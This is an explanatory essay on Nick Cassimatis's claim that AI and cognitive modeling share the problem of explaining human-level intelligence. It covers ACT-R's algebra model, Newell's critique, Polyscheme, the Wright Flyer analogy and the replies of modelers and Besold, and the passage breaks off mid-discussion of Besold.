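# Nick Cassimatis's claim that AI and cognitive modeling share the same problem

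## The essay, its author and the two fields it joins

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Modeling Have the Same Problem* (2012), the cognitive scientist Nick Cassimatis argued that artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive modeling both have to explain how unintelligent components, such as neurons or transistors, can combine to generate human-level intelligence. He called this the intelligence problem, and defined human-level intelligence as the ability to deal with the same situations as a human, with the same competence. AI researchers try to build machines that behave intelligently. Cognitive modelers, who work mostly within psychology, write programs meant to reproduce how people perform a mental task, and check them against human data. Cassimatis concluded that understanding the human mind is partly an AI problem, and that modelers will not solve it just by fitting programs to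 experimental data.

### Cognitive modeling and cognitive architectures

A small program for solving algebra equations shows what cognitive modelers do. Anderson, Reder and Lebiere (1996), in *Working Memory*, asked 15 students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University to solve equations in their heads while remembering a string of two, four or six digits. Some equations contained only numbers and the unknown, such as 3x + 2 = 8. In others, the letters a and b stood in for two of the numbers, and people had to replace them with the first two digits of the string. Each person solved 240 equations. A computer recorded how long each solution took, whether it was right, and whether the person could recall the digits afterwards.

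The researchers then wrote a program to do the same job. It has a memory of facts, such as 4 + 2 = 6, and a set of if-then rules, which modelers call production rules. Given the equation x/a − b = 4 and a string that starts with 3 and 2, it applies seven rules in turn:

1. Replace a with the first remembered digit: x/3 − b = 4.
2. Replace b with the second: x/3 − 2 = 4.
3. Undo the subtraction: x/3 = 4 + 2.
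4. Add: x/3 = 6.
5. Undo the division: x = 3 × 6.
6. Multiply: x = 18.
7. Type the answer.

Every rule but the last needs something from memory: a digit, a sum, or the knowledge that addition undoes subtraction. The theory behind the program assumes that people have a fixed amount of attention, which they divide among all the symbols of the equation and all the digits of the string. The more they hold in mind, the smaller the share for each item, and the slower and less reliable each retrieval becomes. For an equation with d symbols and a string of s digits, the item that a person is trying to retrieve has an activation of A = 5/(d + s). The predicted solution time is then

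time = m × T + n × B × e^(−bA)

where m is the number of rules, n is the number of retrievals, and T is the time that a rule takes apart from retrieval. B and b set how strongly activation affects speed. The researchers estimated T at 0.74 seconds, B at 1.88 seconds and b at 3.16. For the equation above (seven rules, six retrievals, seven symbols) the formula gives about 7.1 seconds for someone remembering two digits and 8.5 seconds for someone remembering six.

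A similar formula predicts errors. With five adjustable numbers in all, the model matched 36 averages from the experiment without any statistically significant deviation. Still, on equations with letters, remembering six digits instead of two slowed people down by 1.77 seconds, while the model predicted 1.19. The data also didn't determine the adjustable numbers very precisely. When Anderson and colleagues forced one of them to be 50% too high or too low, changing the others could usually compensate. But the data did help to choose between theories, since a simple rival model, with one pool of attention for the equation and another for the digits, fitted much worse. Modelers want this from such a comparison because any algebra program can find x, and the times and errors are evidence about which program works the way people do.

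Only the seven rules are specific to algebra. The memory, the limit on attention and the way rules take effect come from ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed set of mechanisms from which researchers build models of many tasks. Anderson (2008) lists categorization, geometry, air traffic control and driving while talking on a cell phone among the tasks researchers have modeled in ACT-R. Architectures differ in the mechanisms they supply. When a program in Soar, another well-known architecture, cannot choose its next step, it treats the choice as a smaller problem, solves it and stores the solution as a new rule. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) contrasts this procedure with ACT-R's reliance on activation.

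### Newell's complaint

Much of the push toward architectures came from Allen Newell, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who worked in both psychology and AI. Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, commented on a symposium of experimental papers. He admired most of them but worried that they would not add up. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and explored, and 24 either-or questions that they used to explain them, such as nature versus nurture or serial versus parallel processing. Psychologists seemed to him to be playing twenty questions, moving from one small point to the next without really settling any. His example was a new explanation of how people recall sounds played to both ears at once, published in an issue of *Science* he had just received. Researchers had already worked on that puzzle for 18 years and written some hundreds of papers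 about it.

Newell thought one cause was that the same person can do the same task by several quite different methods, so an experimenter who does not know which one the person used cannot interpret the result. Theories of the time named the parts of the mind that a task involved, but left out what he called the control structure, meaning whatever determines which part acts when. Without it, someone could always restart the argument by suggesting another way people might have done the task.

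Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could write complete programs that carry out the experimental task, as the algebra model does. They could take one complex task, such as chess, and study all of it. Or they could build a single program that performs many tasks. According to *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, the third idea took up much of Newell's later career and led to Soar, on which he worked until his death in 1992. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) also traces the line of "unified theories of cognition" to his criticism of task-specific models.

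Researchers still disagree about what would have satisfied Newell. *Centaur* (2024) presents a single model of human behavior across many psychological experiments and describes it as the first to meet most of his criteria. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the unification Newell meant requires cognitive or neural mechanisms shared across the tasks, not just one statistical model that reproduces human data.

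Newell also felt that in AI, unlike psychology, "we have the ingredients of accumulation", because people kept producing programs that did everything their predecessors did and more. Three decades later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*, Cassimatis endorsed Newell's criticism of experimental psychology and added that cognitive modeling, at its best, avoids many of the mistakes Newell warned about. But he complained that a cognitive modeling program can fit the data on its task very well without making any progress on the intelligence problem.

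### Cassimatis and Polyscheme

Cassimatis had trained in both fields. According to Khan's podcast interview *Nick Cassimatis*, he has undergraduate and doctoral degrees in cognitive and computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a master's degree in child psychology from Stanford. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, supervised his doctorate. Cassimatis's thesis, *Polyscheme* (2002), describes his own cognitive architecture.

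AI programs represent knowledge and draw conclusions from it in many ways. Some use logical statements, some use neural networks, and some use scripts, which describe how a familiar kind of event usually unfolds. Each suits only some aspects of a situation, and a person seems to need several at once. Cassimatis therefore gave Polyscheme a set of "specialists", each of which models one aspect of the world in its own format. All the specialists focus on the same thing at the same time, share their information about it, and then move on to the next thing. Each method of reasoning, such as searching through possibilities or considering what would have happened otherwise, becomes a particular way of choosing what to focus on next, so the specialists can mix methods within a single problem.

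He tested this in a system called S6, which reasons about a simple physical world seen in two dimensions. Its specialists cover time, space, events, causality, paths and the identity of objects. S6 infers events it cannot see, predicts what will happen, and revises its conclusions when it gets new information. Many of the test scenarios came from experiments on what infants and young children know about physical objects. Cassimatis counted S6 a success because it reasoned correctly about these scenarios. A modeler in the ACT-R tradition would also have wanted to know whether it was slow or mistaken on the same problems as children. He took the result as evidence that the same few mechanisms underlie much of human thought, an idea he later developed as the cognitive substrate hypothesis.

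Cassimatis became a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where he wrote both versions of the essay. He also founded SkyPhrase, a company whose software let people search services such as Gmail and Twitter with conversational questions. Yahoo bought it in December 2013 for an undisclosed sum, as TNW reported in *Yahoo acquires natural language search specialist SkyPhrase* (2013), and the team joined Yahoo's research division. Cassimatis did research at Yahoo and later at Samsung. When Khan interviewed him, he was running Dry.Ai, a platform for building applications with little or no code. In that interview, he expressed doubts about how far large language models would go.

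### The two versions

The first version dates from March 2006, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a series of symposia at Stanford. *AAAI 2006 Spring Symposium Reports* names Christian Lebiere, one of the three researchers behind the algebra model, as chair of the symposium at which Cassimatis's paper appeared. The organizers of AAAI's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2006) asked whether cognitive science could help with "AI-hard" problems, an informal name for problems that seem to require something close to full human intelligence. They also asked what those problems, and the techniques people had tried on them, could do for cognitive science. Some contributors answered the first question in their titles, such as "For Problems Sufficiently Hard … AI Needs CogSci" in AAAI's list of papers. Cassimatis concentrated on the second question in his paper, "Artificial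 Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem".

Six years later he revised the paper as chapter 2 of Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). Most of the text is the same, often word for word. He changed "cognitive science" to "cognitive modeling" in the title, and "cognitive scientists" to "cognitive modelers" at the start of the abstract. The narrower term suits the essay better. In both versions Cassimatis gives linguistics, neuroscience and experimental psychology a few paragraphs each and then discusses cognitive modeling at length, because he believed that understanding human cognition is ultimately a job for modelers.

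The more substantial additions qualify his definition of human-level intelligence. Cassimatis wrote that a machine might fail in some situations because of its body rather than its programming. For example, a machine without hands or a face would struggle to converse as well as a human when gestures and expressions matter. He wrote that researchers may eventually have to decide which situations count, but he thought they could generally put this off because machines were still so far from human ability.

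He also rejected the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if its conversation convinces people that it is human. He pointed out that the invention of the airplane was an advance in artificial flight even though nobody mistook the airplane for a bird. His definition concerns what a system can do, so a machine could meet it without seeming human.

Other changes are minor. He added a few references and softened some phrases. For example, in 2006 he described cognitive science as "nowhere near" explaining human intelligence, and in 2012 as "quite far" from it. The argument did not change, including its premise that no known program exhibits human-level intelligence.

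### The 2012 volume

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, not as a collection of skills for particular jobs. The computer scientists Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel edited the book because this small field had no widely accepted theory and its theoretical discussions tended to be highly technical and mixed up with the details of particular systems. They invited researchers to explain the theoretical issues they considered most important, in language that a reader with a modest scientific background could follow. In their introduction, Wang and Goertzel complained that mainstream AI had split into narrow specialties whose results did not combine into a generally intelligent system. Newell had made a similar complaint about psychology, though he had thought AI was doing better.

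The editors sorted the chapters into three groups, on the objective of AGI research, on methods and architectures, and on particular challenges. Cassimatis's chapter opens the first group, right after the introduction. The editors called it a "natural entry to the discussion" because many AGI researchers, though not all, aim to build computer models of human intelligence, which makes their work similar to cognitive modeling. They say the chapter shows the need for an "intelligence science", Cassimatis's name for a new subfield devoted to the intelligence problem. They say it also shows the need for carefully selected challenge problems that researchers must solve "by modeling the right data".

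That summary is accurate but shifts the emphasis. Cassimatis was mainly telling cognitive scientists that they needed AI. The editors were writing for AI researchers and used his chapter to point out how much AGI resembles cognitive science. Their summary reflects his criticism of data fitting only in the words "the right data".

His chapter also gave them a human-level target to compare with the others in the group. In *Beyond the Octopus*, Adams and Burbeck (2012) describe a "ladder" of intelligence on which researchers would reproduce the abilities of animals such as octopuses before attempting a human-like mind. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) sets human psychology aside because he thinks modeling it will probably be messy, and instead defines an ideally rational agent mathematically.

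## Why Cassimatis holds that understanding the mind is an AI problem

Physicists explain atoms and molecules with laws that don't involve purposes or creative problem solving, yet people are made of atoms and molecules, have purposes and solve problems creatively. Cassimatis therefore called the intelligence problem a major challenge, and perhaps the last one, to the naturalistic view of the world on which much of cognitive science rests. He gave three puzzles about everyday thinking as examples of what a solution would have to explain, and did not claim to have discovered them.

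### Three puzzles

The qualification problem is to explain how people so quickly find the exceptions to what they know. A hill symbol on a map means that there is a hill there, unless the mapmaker wanted to deceive people, developers have since leveled the hill, or the map shows shifting sand dunes. The exceptions have exceptions too. Suppose a hiker sees the symbol and expects a hill, but then notices that the map shows dunes and stops expecting one, because dunes move. If she then learns that the mapmakers constantly update the map from satellite images, she expects the hill again.

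A programmer could write the rule about hill symbols with a list of exceptions, but the list would never end, and a program that checked every item before trusting a map would be very slow. Cassimatis pointed out that nobody could have foreseen or learned all these exceptions in advance, yet people recognize them almost instantly. People seem to infer at least some of the exceptions from other things they know, such as how wind moves sand.

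The relevance problem is how people search the enormous amount they know and find, often in less than a second, the part that bears on what they see or hear. Someone who hears "Can we move it to Thursday?" knows many facts about Thursdays, moving things and the speaker, but needs to recall the one about next week's dentist appointment.

The integration problem arises because people combine several kinds of reasoning. The hiker might estimate how likely it is that the map is out of date, remember a similar map that misled her, and deduce from the flat ground ahead that the hill has gone. Researchers had good models of probabilistic, memory-based and logical reasoning, but these models used such different methods that it was hard to see how one mind could do all three. The specialists in Polyscheme were Cassimatis's own attempt to solve this problem.

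### Success by other standards

Cassimatis complained that researchers can do excellent work by the standards of their own field and still make little progress on these puzzles, though he did not think that cognitive science was on the wrong track.

Many linguists, for example, want a formal theory that predicts which sentences people will accept as grammatical. At various times, the grammars of Noam Chomsky and his students generated enormous numbers of possible sentence structures and then ruled out the ungrammatical ones. People could hardly sort through so many in the second or two they need to understand a sentence. The linguists did not see this as a serious objection, because they were describing what a speaker knows and left the mechanisms that use this knowledge to others. Neuroscientists typically find that certain brain regions are active during a certain kind of thinking, which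 helps show where the thinking happens but doesn't explain how it works. Experimental psychologists value accurate and precise theories, whatever level of intelligence they explain. Cassimatis expected a surprising finding about memory for places, which people share with other mammals, to win more praise than another routine experiment on high-level reasoning.

Cassimatis was just as critical of AI research. Some AI researchers prove that an algorithm meets a mathematical standard, such as converging on the probabilities given by probability theory. But people often fail to meet such standards, and he suspected that any system able to solve the problems people solve must make some of the same errors. Other AI researchers show that their program is faster or more accurate than its rivals at a task such as labeling parts of speech, but nobody asks them to show that it brings human-level intelligence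 any closer.

Cassimatis supported these claims about incentives with examples, not with evidence about what journals publish or whom universities hire. The examples are enough to support his modest point that success in these fields does not guarantee progress on the intelligence problem, but they don't show that the work contributes little to it. To explain how people understand sentences so quickly, for example, a researcher must first know what people work out when they understand one, and a theory of grammar supplies part of that.

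### The model fit imperative

Cassimatis thought cognitive modeling was indispensable, but not enough by itself. He wrote that nobody can be sure they understand how the brain solves the intelligence problem without both a program that behaves as intelligently as a person and some way of knowing that the program's mechanisms, "or at least its behavior", reflect what goes on in people.

Modelers had good methods for comparing programs with people. Ideally, a single model with a few adjustable numbers predicts the data from many tasks, and Cassimatis agreed that this is good evidence that people have mechanisms roughly like those in the model. He called the drive to do this kind of work the model fit imperative, but objected that it does not guide modelers toward the mechanisms that matter for intelligence. Someone can fit a model of memory closely to data without asking how people find the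 one relevant fact among millions.

He illustrated this with two projects that he considered among the best. Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth had modeled some of the memory processes people use to understand sentences. Cassimatis thought that the field could produce a dozen more models as good as that one and still have little idea how people work out what a speaker means but does not say. John Anderson had used brain activity during algebra to confirm that parts of ACT-R correspond to real brain mechanisms. But Anderson had said in a talk at Rensselaer that such models apply only where the steps are set in advance, not where people have to figure out the solution. The seven-rule algebra model has the same limit, since its designers supplied the steps.

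Cassimatis compared the study of intelligence with the study of flight. He imagined a field called aviary science, whose members want to understand birds, and a branch called aviary modeling, whose members build computer models of them. The modelers could predict mating patterns and how fast a bird flaps its wings, given its speed and weight. They could do this very well and still not know how something made of parts that fall to the ground can stay in the air.

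Fitting data could even slow researchers down. The Wright brothers' first powered airplane, the Wright Flyer, yielded no predictions about birds, and its wings didn't flap. By the standards of aviary modeling, it was not much of an achievement. If the brothers had tried to meet those standards, they might have spent decades studying flapping rates and building a machine that flapped before they returned to the principles that keep a wing in the air.

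His corresponding example for the mind was a computer assistant that could discuss a person's schedule as well as a human assistant can, taking in new information, answering questions and asking for clarification when it was unsure. To build it, researchers would have had to get a program to combine sound, grammar, meaning and social knowledge within milliseconds, and to pick the right facts out of millions. Cassimatis asked whether anyone would seriously tell them that they had learned nothing about the mind because the assistant's reaction times and error rates did not quite match people's. If the program had dozens of components, they might need years of experiments to calibrate each one, with no assurance that these were the components that mattered, and they would have to put off publishing their ideas in the meantime.

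His example relies on a guess that such a system was "very likely" to contain powerful new ideas that would help cognitive science, because every method known at the time had failed. The guess was reasonable, but an idea can be new and powerful even if the brain doesn't use it.

### The step from data to programs

Cassimatis argued that understanding human intelligence is "a kind of AI problem" because the first fact to explain is that people are intelligent. A model can explain this only if it behaves intelligently itself, and writing such programs is a goal of AI. He expected readers to object that every science advances by fitting models to data, and replied that data come at different levels of detail. Reaction times and errors are useful for a task such as algebra, because modelers can use them to choose among the many programs that already do it. But no known program had human-level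 intelligence, so modelers had no programs to choose between and needed to start with the much less detailed fact that people are intelligent.

Most people would have agreed in 2006 or 2012 that no program had human-level intelligence. Cassimatis's assumption that modelers have no use for detailed data until they have a working program is easier to question. People who think aloud while solving a problem reveal some of their intermediate steps, which can give a modeler ideas for a program. Modelers could also divide human intelligence into smaller tasks, such as remembering a list, for which they already have several programs to choose from. They could find the right program for each task and hope to combine the results.

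The newsletter post *What cognitive science can learn from AI* casts doubt on that hope by pointing out that the best solution to each task on its own may be quite different from the one that handles all of them fairly well. Natural intelligence has to handle many tasks, while most cognitive models cover a single simple experiment. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) makes a related case for experiments and models that come closer to the breadth of natural settings. If this is right, modelers who work on one task at a time could collect well-tested parts that aren't part of any whole mind. This is a better argument for Cassimatis's position than the lack of candidate programs, because it would still apply after someone had built such a program.

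The argument gives cognitive scientists a strong reason to follow AI, since they need mechanisms that can produce intelligence and AI researchers are looking for them. Cassimatis noted that AI researchers had already helped to develop neural networks, production rules and other techniques that modelers use. Lewis's (1999) encyclopedia entry *Cognitive modeling, symbolic* similarly describes modeling as a field that takes its questions from psychology and often its techniques from AI.

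Cassimatis gave AI researchers much less reason to follow cognitive science than he gave cognitive scientists to follow AI. Engineers could meet his definition of human-level intelligence with mechanisms unlike any in the brain. Psychology may still help them, as the experiments with children helped Cassimatis, but his argument doesn't show that they need it. He therefore made a better case that the two fields share a problem than that each depends on the other. Cognitive modelers also have to find out whether people use the mechanism that works, so the shared problem is only part of their job.

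### What the Wright Flyer explained

The history of the Wright brothers supports much of the analogy. Centennial of Flight's *The Experiments of 1899* quotes Wilbur Wright's recollection that he and Orville were reading about the appearance and habits of birds when they realized they were really interested in how birds fly. Cassimatis draws almost the same distinction between aviary science and the flight problem.

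But the Wright brothers did learn from birds. In a letter reproduced by Smithsonian Education, Wilbur described how buzzards tipped sideways by a gust seemed to recover by twisting their wingtips, one up and the other down. The Wrights balanced their own machines by twisting the wings. Cassimatis was right that they did not start from detailed data on bird flight, but watching birds helped them with balance, one of their main problems. Observing how people do something that a program cannot yet do could help AI researchers in the same way.

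It is less clear how much the Flyer explained about birds. Its wings held it up while propellers drove it forward, whereas birds get their forward thrust by flapping. The Flyer therefore did not explain flapping, the study of which is Cassimatis's example of a distraction. More than 90 years after the Wrights' first powered flight, *The Mystery of Flight* (Stewart, 1996) reported that scientists were only just close to figuring out how animals fly. One difficulty was that they could not see the air moving around the wings. The aerodynamics researcher Geoff Spedding got around this with clouds of tiny helium-filled soap bubbles, which float in place until something disturbs the air.

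Cassimatis wrote that without the Wright Flyer, nobody could be confident that what we know about bird flight is enough to explain it. That may be true, but the Flyer did not provide the rest of the explanation. Similarly, a program that converses as well as a person would prove that its mechanisms are sufficient for conversation, but researchers would still need evidence that people's mechanisms are similar, which is the second item on Cassimatis's own list.

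### Ability, breadth and parsimony

In 2008 Cassimatis published a fuller version of the argument with Paul Bello and Pat Langley. They proposed three criteria for judging a model of higher-order cognition, such as reasoning and conversation. The first is ability, or how well the model reasons, solves problems, converses and learns compared with people. The second is breadth, the range of situations in which it can do so. The third is parsimony, which favors models with fewer and simpler mechanisms. Cassimatis, Bello and Langley argued that a close fit to quantitative data is valuable for other reasons but does not address any of these criteria.

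They also recommended five activities, drawing on the history of cognitive science, on other sciences and on current research:

- building models within a cognitive architecture
- doing AI research
- measuring a model's ability and extending it
- finding common structure in different domains
- trying to explain several phenomena with one model

Cassimatis had already tried the fourth when he showed how a program could analyze a sentence's grammar with the mechanisms it uses to reason about physical objects.

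Parsimony fills a gap in the original essay, because a program made of ten thousand unrelated tricks could do very well on ability and breadth alone while explaining little about how intelligence arises from simpler parts. But a parsimonious program need not resemble a person, since evolution may have produced a mind with many untidy mechanisms. The 2008 article also separated these criteria too sharply from data fitting. When modelers fit data from many tasks with the same few mechanisms, as Cassimatis said the best of them do, they give some evidence of both breadth and parsimony.

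### The modelers' reply

Modelers have good reason to care about detail because, as Lewis explained, an infinite number of programs can produce the same behavior. Two programs may both answer 8 when asked for 5 + 3, one by looking up the sum and the other by counting up from 5, so their answers alone can't show which is more like a person. But if people take longer over 5 + 3 than over 5 + 2, and longer still over 5 + 4, that favors the counting program. Modelers can also use eye movements, patterns of error, and how fast people learn a skill or transfer it to a new task. A program that matches people only in its answers shows that one method is sufficient, which Lewis called the weakest correspondence between a model and human thought. In the strongest, the program goes through the same intermediate steps as a person.

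The same applies to the scheduling assistant. If two companies built equally good assistants that worked in different ways, at most one could work the way people do, and we couldn't tell which from their competence alone. Cassimatis could accept this, because he too asked for evidence about mechanisms. He disagreed with the modelers mostly about what to do first. Their reply is weaker on that question, because detailed data cannot identify the right program if nobody has written it. Lewis himself put basic function first on his list of constraints, because a model must perform the task at least roughly before it can be correct.

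Modelers had also begun to ask for more than a good fit. In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere, two of the researchers behind the algebra model, proposed the Newell test. They took from Newell's writings 12 things a theory of the mind should account for, including acting as fast as people do, using vast amounts of knowledge, combining different kinds of knowledge, understanding language and learning. Newell had complained that theorists of short-term memory never showed how people could function intelligently with the limits their theories described. Cassimatis made a very similar complaint about models of memory.

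Anderson and Lebiere graded their own theory, ACT-R, on a scale from "best" to "worst". They gave it "best" for speed, "mixed" for using vast knowledge and for combining different kinds of knowledge, and "worse" for language. The two criteria graded "mixed" largely overlap with Cassimatis's relevance and integration problems. Leading modelers had thus recognized these gaps three years before his essay, though they thought the field was paying too little attention to such criteria. They treated breadth as an addition to a good fit with experimental data, whereas he wanted researchers to be able to pursue ability first.

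Taatgen (2004), in *Poppering the Newell Test*, objected that the test emphasizes what a theory should cover but does too little to exclude theories that make false predictions. He thought Newell's list could be the basis for a stricter test. His objection also applies to the three criteria of 2008. A program might converse brilliantly on every subject and still predict mistakes that people never make, yet it would be no worse by any of the three criteria.

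Others in cognitive science shared Cassimatis's frustration. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Research Methods in Cognitive Science*, Davies and Francis (2013) told a story about Car World, where scholars build ever faster cars. A student proposes a vehicle that can fly. Her committee asks whether it will be faster than existing cars or have better traction, and she has to admit it will lose traction when it takes off. One member doubts that she can show any contribution without a quantitative comparison, and another suggests that she use her theories to make a car.

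Davies and Francis also described practical obstacles. Modelers who run their own experiments have less time for their models, and those who use other people's data can study only what those people chose to measure and publish. And a close match between a model's output and people's does not prove that the model works the way people do, which takes separate experiments to establish. This also limits the modelers' reply, because detailed data can rule out many programs without identifying the right one.

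Their alternative was to accept other kinds of evidence. They argued that getting a program to do something new is itself a result, because many theories that look plausible on paper don't work. Researchers can also remove parts of a program one at a time to see which ones its abilities depend on. This partly answers Cassimatis's worry about an assistant with dozens of components, because its builders could learn which components matter to the program without running an experiment on people for each one. They would still have to study people to find out whether the same components matter in human minds.

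## How Cassimatis would change research, and Besold's objection

Cassimatis thought that researchers had sensible career reasons for avoiding the intelligence problem. Proving a theorem, fitting reaction times or measuring brain activity is easier when the work does not also have to explain human intelligence. Researchers who attempt both compete with colleagues who attempt only one. Cassimatis therefore closed his essay with five guidelines, several of which concern what a field should reward.

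### The five guidelines

Cassimatis wanted intelligence science to have its own standards and funding. He pointed out that nobody can seriously propose a comprehensive theory of grammar that leaves out verbs. Similarly, nobody in the new field could propose a comprehensive theory of the mind, or a cognitive architecture, without at least addressing the qualification, relevance and integration problems.

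His second guideline was to model the right data, starting with the fact that people are intelligent. Psychologists might ask whether language learning follows a power law or a logarithmic one. Cassimatis thought this question premature while nobody could explain how people learn a language at all. He suggested that a model of physical reasoning should have to draw the same conclusions as people before researchers could publish it or renew their grant. This would make it difficult for them to leave out an important mechanism just because it was hard to build.

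He also asked cognitive scientists to take AI seriously. He wrote that before AI, many philosophers and psychologists were afraid that proposing mental representations would introduce mysticism or a homunculus, a little person inside the head who does the understanding. A computer program can store and use representations without any such person.

Chess seemed to be evidence against Cassimatis's claim, because chess programs had succeeded largely by searching through huge numbers of moves, which tells us little about how humans play. He replied that researchers had picked the wrong next goal when they tried to turn programs that already played well into grandmasters. If they had instead tried to make the programs learn new games and transfer skills between games, he argued, brute force would not have been enough, and the new ideas they needed would probably have had some bearing on human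 intelligence.

He was at least partly right. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method, starting from the rules and playing against itself, which took ideas that the earlier chess programs lacked. But AlphaZero trained separately for each game, so it did not transfer its skill in the way Cassimatis had in mind. It also played millions of practice games, far more than people need to learn.

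The fourth guideline was to have a success. Many AI researchers had retreated from human-level intelligence to more tractable problems or practical applications, which Cassimatis thought amounted to giving up on the goal "in our lifetimes". But many people now dismissed anything short of full human-level AI as hype, and researchers had no good way to prove that an advance was important if it had no immediate application. So Cassimatis's last guideline was to develop realistic metrics.

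The metrics may matter more than the separate field. By 2012 AGI researchers had their own regular conferences and publications, but Wang and Goertzel acknowledged in their introduction that the field still had no consensus on its objective or methods. Although AGI was not the subfield of cognitive science that Cassimatis had proposed, its example suggests that researchers can have their own journals and still not agree on what counts as progress.

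### Tests with hidden objects

Cassimatis based his advice about metrics on his tests of his Polyscheme model of physical reasoning. The tests used events that were partly hidden from view. For example, an object might pass behind a screen and a similar one come out on the other side, and the model had to work out whether they were the same object. He borrowed some scenarios from research on children and wrote others himself. Whenever he found a class of scenarios that needed a different kind of reasoning, he extended the model to handle it.

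He drew four criteria for a good test from this experience. One is that it should be too difficult to pass without a real advance. To reason about hidden events, a program has to withdraw conclusions when new information contradicts them, combine what it sees with what it infers, and deal with the frame problem, which is working out what stays the same when something happens.

A good test should also be easy, meaning that it avoids unnecessary complications. A program needs to know far less to reason about balls and screens than about Middle East politics, so its designers can work on the reasoning itself without first collecting a huge number of facts.

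The test should be incremental, so that researchers can show progress without solving the whole problem. A new component that lets the model handle a much wider set of scenarios counts as an advance, even if the model still fails on many others. The test should also be general, raising issues that matter in other domains too.

These are sensible requirements, but they leave out who should write the test. Cassimatis chose the scenarios, wrote some of them and revised the model until it could handle them. The model's success therefore shows that one program can handle all of those scenarios, but is weaker evidence that it could handle a new one. A modeler who adjusts a program until it fits the data runs much the same risk. Cassimatis could have reduced this risk by asking other people to write new scenarios and keep them secret until the model was finished.

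### Why AI might need the study of people

Cassimatis gave AI researchers a stronger reason to study the human mind in a magazine article, also from 2006, about his cognitive substrate hypothesis.

The article starts from what Cassimatis called the profusion problem, which is that even a narrow program seems to need an enormous amount of knowledge and many different methods. Suppose someone asks a football-schedule program, "When is the first Pittsburgh Steelers game after my daughter's birthday?" The program needs to know about the person's family. If the question is about the first game after Thanksgiving or the next full moon, the program needs to know about holidays or astronomy. The need for many methods brings back the integration problem, since researchers had quite different algorithms for recognizing speech, analyzing grammar and guessing what a speaker wants. Cassimatis doubted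 that machine learning would get around this, because most learning methods were designed for one kind of algorithm, such as a neural network.

People can think about airplanes, parliaments and stock markets, none of which existed when the human brain evolved. Cassimatis inferred that they must do this with older mechanisms, which evolved partly for dealing with physical objects and other people, and some way of adapting those mechanisms to new subjects. He hypothesized that a fairly small set of problems underlies all the rest. Once researchers had built a machine that solved these problems as well as people do, he expected that adapting it to everything else would be relatively easy. His first guess at the list was reasoning about time, space, parts and wholes, categories, causes, uncertainty, beliefs and desires.

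His evidence came from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who had shown that a few basic concepts can represent the meanings of many apparently unrelated sentences. Jackendoff used the same concept, GO, for movement in different domains. "John entered the room" describes movement along a path that ends in the room. He represented "John became drunk" as movement to a state, "Class extended to 9pm" as movement through time, and "John received $100" as the movement of money to a new owner.

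Cassimatis also cited psychological experiments in which people consistently matched the verb "push" with a picture of figures arranged horizontally and "respect" with one of figures arranged vertically. This may be because people think of respecting someone as looking up to them. In a related experiment, people found sentences with verbs like "respect" harder to understand while they looked at objects arranged horizontally. Neuroscientists had also repeatedly found activity in visual and motor regions of the brain when people thought about things they could not see or touch.

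This evidence suggests that people use some of the same mechanisms for physical and abstract thought. It does not show that abstract thought depends mainly on these mechanisms, since a picture could interfere with understanding a sentence even if people don't use pictures to understand it. It also does not show that extending physical and social reasoning to other subjects is easy. Other primates also deal with objects and with each other, but they have no parliaments or stock markets. So a large part of the difficulty may lie in the mechanisms that adapt old abilities to new subjects.

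If the hypothesis is true, AI researchers have a practical reason to read psychology and linguistics. They could use evidence about people to decide which few problems to solve first. Cassimatis added that the hypothesis would be useful even if it held for most domains but not all.

### How the parser treats a sentence

To test the idea, Cassimatis used his model of infants' physical reasoning to parse sentences, that is, to work out their grammatical structure. Grammar and physics look very different, but he noticed that speaking a word, like a physical event, happens at a certain time, belongs to a category and can be part of a larger event. He could therefore describe a sentence to the model in the notation he already used for objects and collisions.

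One of his examples was "The dog John bought bit him." The model's analysis of it involves several inferences:

1. The input is six events in order, one for each word, with a category for each, such as noun or verb.
2. The first four words form a larger event, the noun phrase "the dog John bought", just as several small physical events can make up a bigger one.
3. "Bought" requires a buyer and something bought. The model identifies the buyer with "John".
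4. No word after "bought" names the thing bought. The model infers that there is one anyway and identifies it with the dog.
5. "Bit" requires a biter, which the model identifies with the whole phrase "the dog John bought". "Him" fills the place of the one bitten.

The fourth inference resembles one people make about physical events. If a vase falls off a shelf, something must have pushed it, even if nobody saw the push. If there are claw marks on the shelf, the push may have been the same event as a cat's walk along it. Similarly, the model can treat finding who "him" refers to as determining whether two names belong to the same object.

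Cassimatis reported that once he had found these correspondences, building the parser took very little extra work and no new algorithms. This is a good demonstration that one set of mechanisms can serve two domains, and it is what he meant when he called physical reasoning a general test.

But Cassimatis found the correspondences himself. He had listed automating that step as part of his research program, and for the time being he assumed existing work on analogy would provide much of the solution. He also supplied the rules of grammar, such as the rule that a transitive verb takes an object. The article gives no figures for how many sentences the parser could handle or how it compared with other parsers. A parser also finds only the structure of a sentence, while the essay's hardest questions about language are about how people work out what a speaker means.

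The comparison with physics may also be less surprising because order, category, part and identity are very general ideas. A programmer could also use them to describe a recipe or a tax form, but this would not show that people understand either with the mechanisms they use for falling objects. Cassimatis didn't claim that his notation resembles how the mind represents sentences or objects.

### An extraordinary science

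In 2012 Cassimatis took his complaint about scientific standards further in the article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Must Be an Extraordinary Science*. The cognitive scientist Tarek Besold replied in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Must Be a Science* (2013). According to Besold, Cassimatis argued that normal scientific methods are often irrelevant to human-level AI and can even work against it. Besold answered this criticism but set aside the principles Cassimatis proposed as an alternative.

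Cassimatis called the goals of human-level AI "more concrete and much more ambitious" than those of other sciences. Besold considered this a matter of personal judgment, since physicists' goal of understanding the order of nature is also ambitious.

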